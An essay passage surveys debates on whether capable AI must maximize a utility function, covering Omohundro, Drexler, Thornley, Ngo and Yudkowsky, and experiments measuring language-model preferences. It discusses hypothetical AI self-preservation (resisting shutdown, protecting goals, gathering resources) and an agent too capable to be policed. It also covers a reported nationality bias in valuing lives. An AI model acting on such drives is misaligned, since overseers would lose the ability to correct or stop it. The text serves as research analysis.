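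They also disagreed about what selfish agents would do. Yudkowsky thought that if humans were genuinely selfish, the economy would collapse, or at least need vastly more policing. Hanson thought it would need somewhat more policing, but that a global economy of selfish creatures could survive just fine. A commenter on the post sympathised with Hanson over the irony of the complaint, but was uncomfortable with how casually he assumed AIs would keep respecting human property rights.

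The gap in ability matters here, and a utility function doesn't include it. Suppose a selfish agent could gain $100 by stealing. If it has an even chance of getting caught, a fine of a little over $200 will deter it. If it is so much cleverer than the police that they catch it only once in a hundred thefts, the fine has to be over $10,000. If they can never catch it, no fine will deter it. Hanson's confidence is therefore reasonable for agents that are roughly equal in ability or can police each other, but less so for an agent far more capable than the others. The argument thus returns to whether a takeoff would be local, which was a real dispute.

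### Shah on consistency and goals

Ten years later Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the triviality problem to argue that an AI's consistency doesn't imply that it is dangerous. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reasoning. An agent is "coherent" if its preferences fit a utility function. Any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This includes behaviour, such as twitching on the floor, that isn't directed at a goal in any ordinary sense. So an AI's coherence doesn't imply that it has goals, let alone that it will try to gain power.

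Katja Grace (2021), who founded AI Impacts, set out this argument to answer it. She granted that a money pump works only on someone who regards the result as a loss. People routinely pay an airline to take them away and bring them home again because they want the trip, and as Grace puts it, they are not worried if the airline says it has money-pumped them. Omohundro's traveller may likewise enjoy flying between three cities and be happy to pay $300 a lap.

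Grace concluded that the two sides had different expectations about the physical world and were not only disagreeing about the word "goal-directed". One side holds that coherence, with some further assumptions, makes advanced AI dangerous, and the other holds that it doesn't.

Ronny Fernandez gave another reply in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that every object perfectly maximizes some function, namely the one that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes. But he argued that if it is a *good idea* to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever models it. For example, assuming that a strong chess program is trying to win predicts its moves better than anything else an opponent could work out in the time available. There is no such benefit in assuming that a twitching robot is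 trying to twitch.

This is a sensible repair because it makes the question one that evidence can help answer. We can't show from the theorem that the short, useful kind of utility function will describe a future AI, but we might show it from the way developers build AI. If they train a system by rewarding results, a system that wastes effort going round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to change it. A system that gets good results in many different situations probably has to keep track of what it is trying to achieve. This is a good reason to expect goals of some sort, but it rests on claims about training and what customers pay for, so Shah's criticism still applies to anyone who thought the theorem had already established it.

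### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected to the picture of AI as one agent. He argued that it began as an idealised model of a human decision-maker, and that researchers removed the human values and limitations but kept a "mind-shaped slot". He thought that advanced AI might instead consist of many services, each doing a task such as translating text, designing a part or criticising another system's design.

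He argues in part that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are easy to meet. A system meets them if it never does anything, if it is indifferent between all outcomes, or if it acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. A translation program can use enormous knowledge of the world to turn one sentence into another, and meet the conditions without having any plans. High intelligence therefore doesn't imply a utility function that covers the state of the whole world.

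He also argued that a system made of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. Suppose three services vote on designs X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but by two votes to one the services prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is the traveller's circle again. Committees can have circular preferences in the same way, and many organisations that decide by majority vote have survived for a long time among competitors. This suggests that the pressure to remove every inconsistency is not very strong in practice.

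Drexler pointed out that a user can consult one service and then its rival, which would be impossible if they were a single agent. If one system proposes a plan and another earns its reward by finding faults in it, their failure to cooperate is useful to the user.

Someone who expects a single agent could answer that people can combine services into an agent, and will if agents are more convenient. Drexler accepted that combined services could implement any kind of agent, and wrote that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". He and Omohundro therefore disagreed about what share of capable AI systems would lead to a single rational agent. Omohundro thought almost every sufficiently powerful system would, while Drexler thought the share was much smaller. Neither could measure it, but Drexler's examples show that the theorem gives no reason to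 think it is large.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the claim that an AI must have a utility function to avoid exploitation. People in AI safety had been citing "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years when, in 2023, Thornley checked what the cited theorems state. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments do, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding policies that are worse than some alternative whatever happens, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who claimed in a 2007 paper to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness and continuity.

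Completeness requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This requirement is easy to overlook because it sounds as if it must be true, since the agent has to do something. But an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will take whichever pile we add a dollar to. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. If having no preference meant having equal utility, the album would have the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, so the dollar would be worth nothing.

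An agent with a gap in its preferences seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has an egg and a dollar. It has no objection to swapping both for an album, and then no objection to swapping the album for the egg alone. After the two swaps, it is back to having the egg but has lost the dollar.

Thornley answers that the agent's preferences never forced it to make both swaps. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. This policy protects it against every money pump used to argue for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. The philosopher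 Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they also fail for an agent with a gap in its preferences.

One may reply that an agent with this policy has in effect acquired a new preference. Once it has turned down the egg with the dollar, it will always choose the album over the egg, and an observer who saw only that choice would say that it prefers the album. We could even write down a utility function over whole histories that fits everything it does, for the same reason we could for the robot. Thornley's result is therefore interesting only if outcomes are things like eggs and albums, but the same is true of the arguments he criticises. The claim that advanced AI will maximize utility is trivially true if outcomes are whole histories. It has content only if they are ordinary things, and in that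 case the money pump doesn't prove it.

Continuity has a similar weakness. A machine that would give up any amount of money to avoid any risk of killing someone, however small, violates continuity. It would pay a dollar to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion risk. We may think that wasteful, but the machine gets an outcome it prefers to keeping the dollar, so nobody has used it as a money pump.

Whether to call a money-pump argument a "theorem" is partly a question of wording. Thornley agrees that the arguments exist and says only that they need assumptions that might be false. The more important question is whether capable AI systems could keep gaps in their preferences. If they could, a designer might try to give a machine a gap between finishing its task and being switched off, so that slightly better progress on the task would not lead it to resist shutdown. Omohundro's argument suggests that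 this would fail, because the machine would remove the gap as a weakness. Thornley gives a good reason to doubt this, but no reason to expect that gaps will appear or last unless someone puts them there on purpose.

### Ngo's request for predictions

In the 2021 conversation in which they argued about self-improvement, Ngo also asked Yudkowsky what evidence there was for expected utility theory as an account of intelligence, and whether its predictive successes in economics were important. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, since evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. He said that anyone who connected utility with the discipline of economics was thinking of it far more narrowly than he was.

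Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many new ones, because people had already made the theory's deep predictions on shallower grounds. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but evolutionary psychology still explains why humans don't enjoy rolling down hills instead. His examples for utility were that people want some things more than others, consider some things more likely than others, and look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks one.

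Ngo objected that a deep theory should produce surprises, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed "cheap and indeed invalid" to him. He also pointed out that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, so anyone who rejected his theory would be using some other untested theory instead.

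The two were talking about different theories under one name. The economists' version makes sharp predictions, and some of them are false. The French economist Maurice Allais described the classic case in 1953. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. Writing $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of the three amounts, these choices require

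$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1$$

No assignment of utilities can explain both of the choices people commonly make in Allais's experiment as maximizing expected utility. But these people clearly want some things more than others and act on it. Yudkowsky's broad version of "utility function" is consistent with Allais's results because it either doesn't specify how people combine wants with probabilities or allows them to do it roughly.

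The broad version is therefore safer but less informative. It supports expecting a capable AI to work around obstacles, and the moon landings are relevant evidence for that. It does not support conclusions that need the exact theory, such as the claim that an AI will eventually remove every gap and inconsistency in its preferences. Ngo's worry was reasonable, because a reader who hears "expected utility" may treat the everyday observation as if it had the theorem's authority.

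Yudkowsky made one testable prediction. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible paths through time, and will usually decide how to use its resources by roughly multiplying those weights.

### Utilities measured in language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether language models have something like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection of them and fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing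 $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages are one unit apart and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. Their preferences formed cycles less often, in under 1% of cases for the largest models, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The paper also calculated exchange rates, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

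This test improved on the arguments of 2008 because the outcomes to be compared were fixed before anyone asked the questions. A model could fail it, and small ones often did. But even a program that cares about nothing can be consistent. If it always prefers the description that comes first alphabetically, its preferences will never be circular. The results for lotteries are stronger evidence, since alphabetical order would not reproduce them. Even so, they concern what a model answers when asked to compare two sentences, which may differ from what it does when carrying out a task.

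A modest error in the utilities can also double or halve the exchange rates. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, $a \ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$ but their values of $b$ differ by $d$, the exchange rate is $e^{d/a}$. When $a$ is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten lives for one, but a difference of 0.8 gives only five for one.

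A more basic problem is that the models were forced to choose, which makes preferences look complete. Thornley's egg and album show why completeness can't be assumed. If a model always picked the first option, whatever the order, the researchers counted it as indifferent, but it might instead have had a gap in its preferences or have been refusing to compare lives at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the comparison of lives as a case study in how test design affects results. When they allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o's apparent favouritism largely disappeared.

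An experiment closer to Yudkowsky's prediction would measure a model's preferences by asking it questions, then use those preferences to predict how it spends a limited budget on a long task when its aims conflict. If the predictions held in new situations, and after someone put an obstacle in the model's way, "utility function" would be a useful summary of the model's behaviour. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it contained one.

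### What they disagreed about

Whether every mind "is a utility maximizer" depends on how the term is defined, and whether any "coherence theorems" exist is partly a matter of definition too, but the disagreement about what powerful AI systems will do is substantive. Omohundro expected almost all of them to protect their goals, resist being switched off and gather resources, whatever their design. Drexler expected that very capable systems could keep doing limited tasks without any of these behaviors, and Thornley's agents could avoid exploitation without ever becoming utility maximizers. All three writers could accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so it can't settle which of them is right. What developers reward in training, and what the resulting systems do when somebody tries to stop them, are much better evidence.
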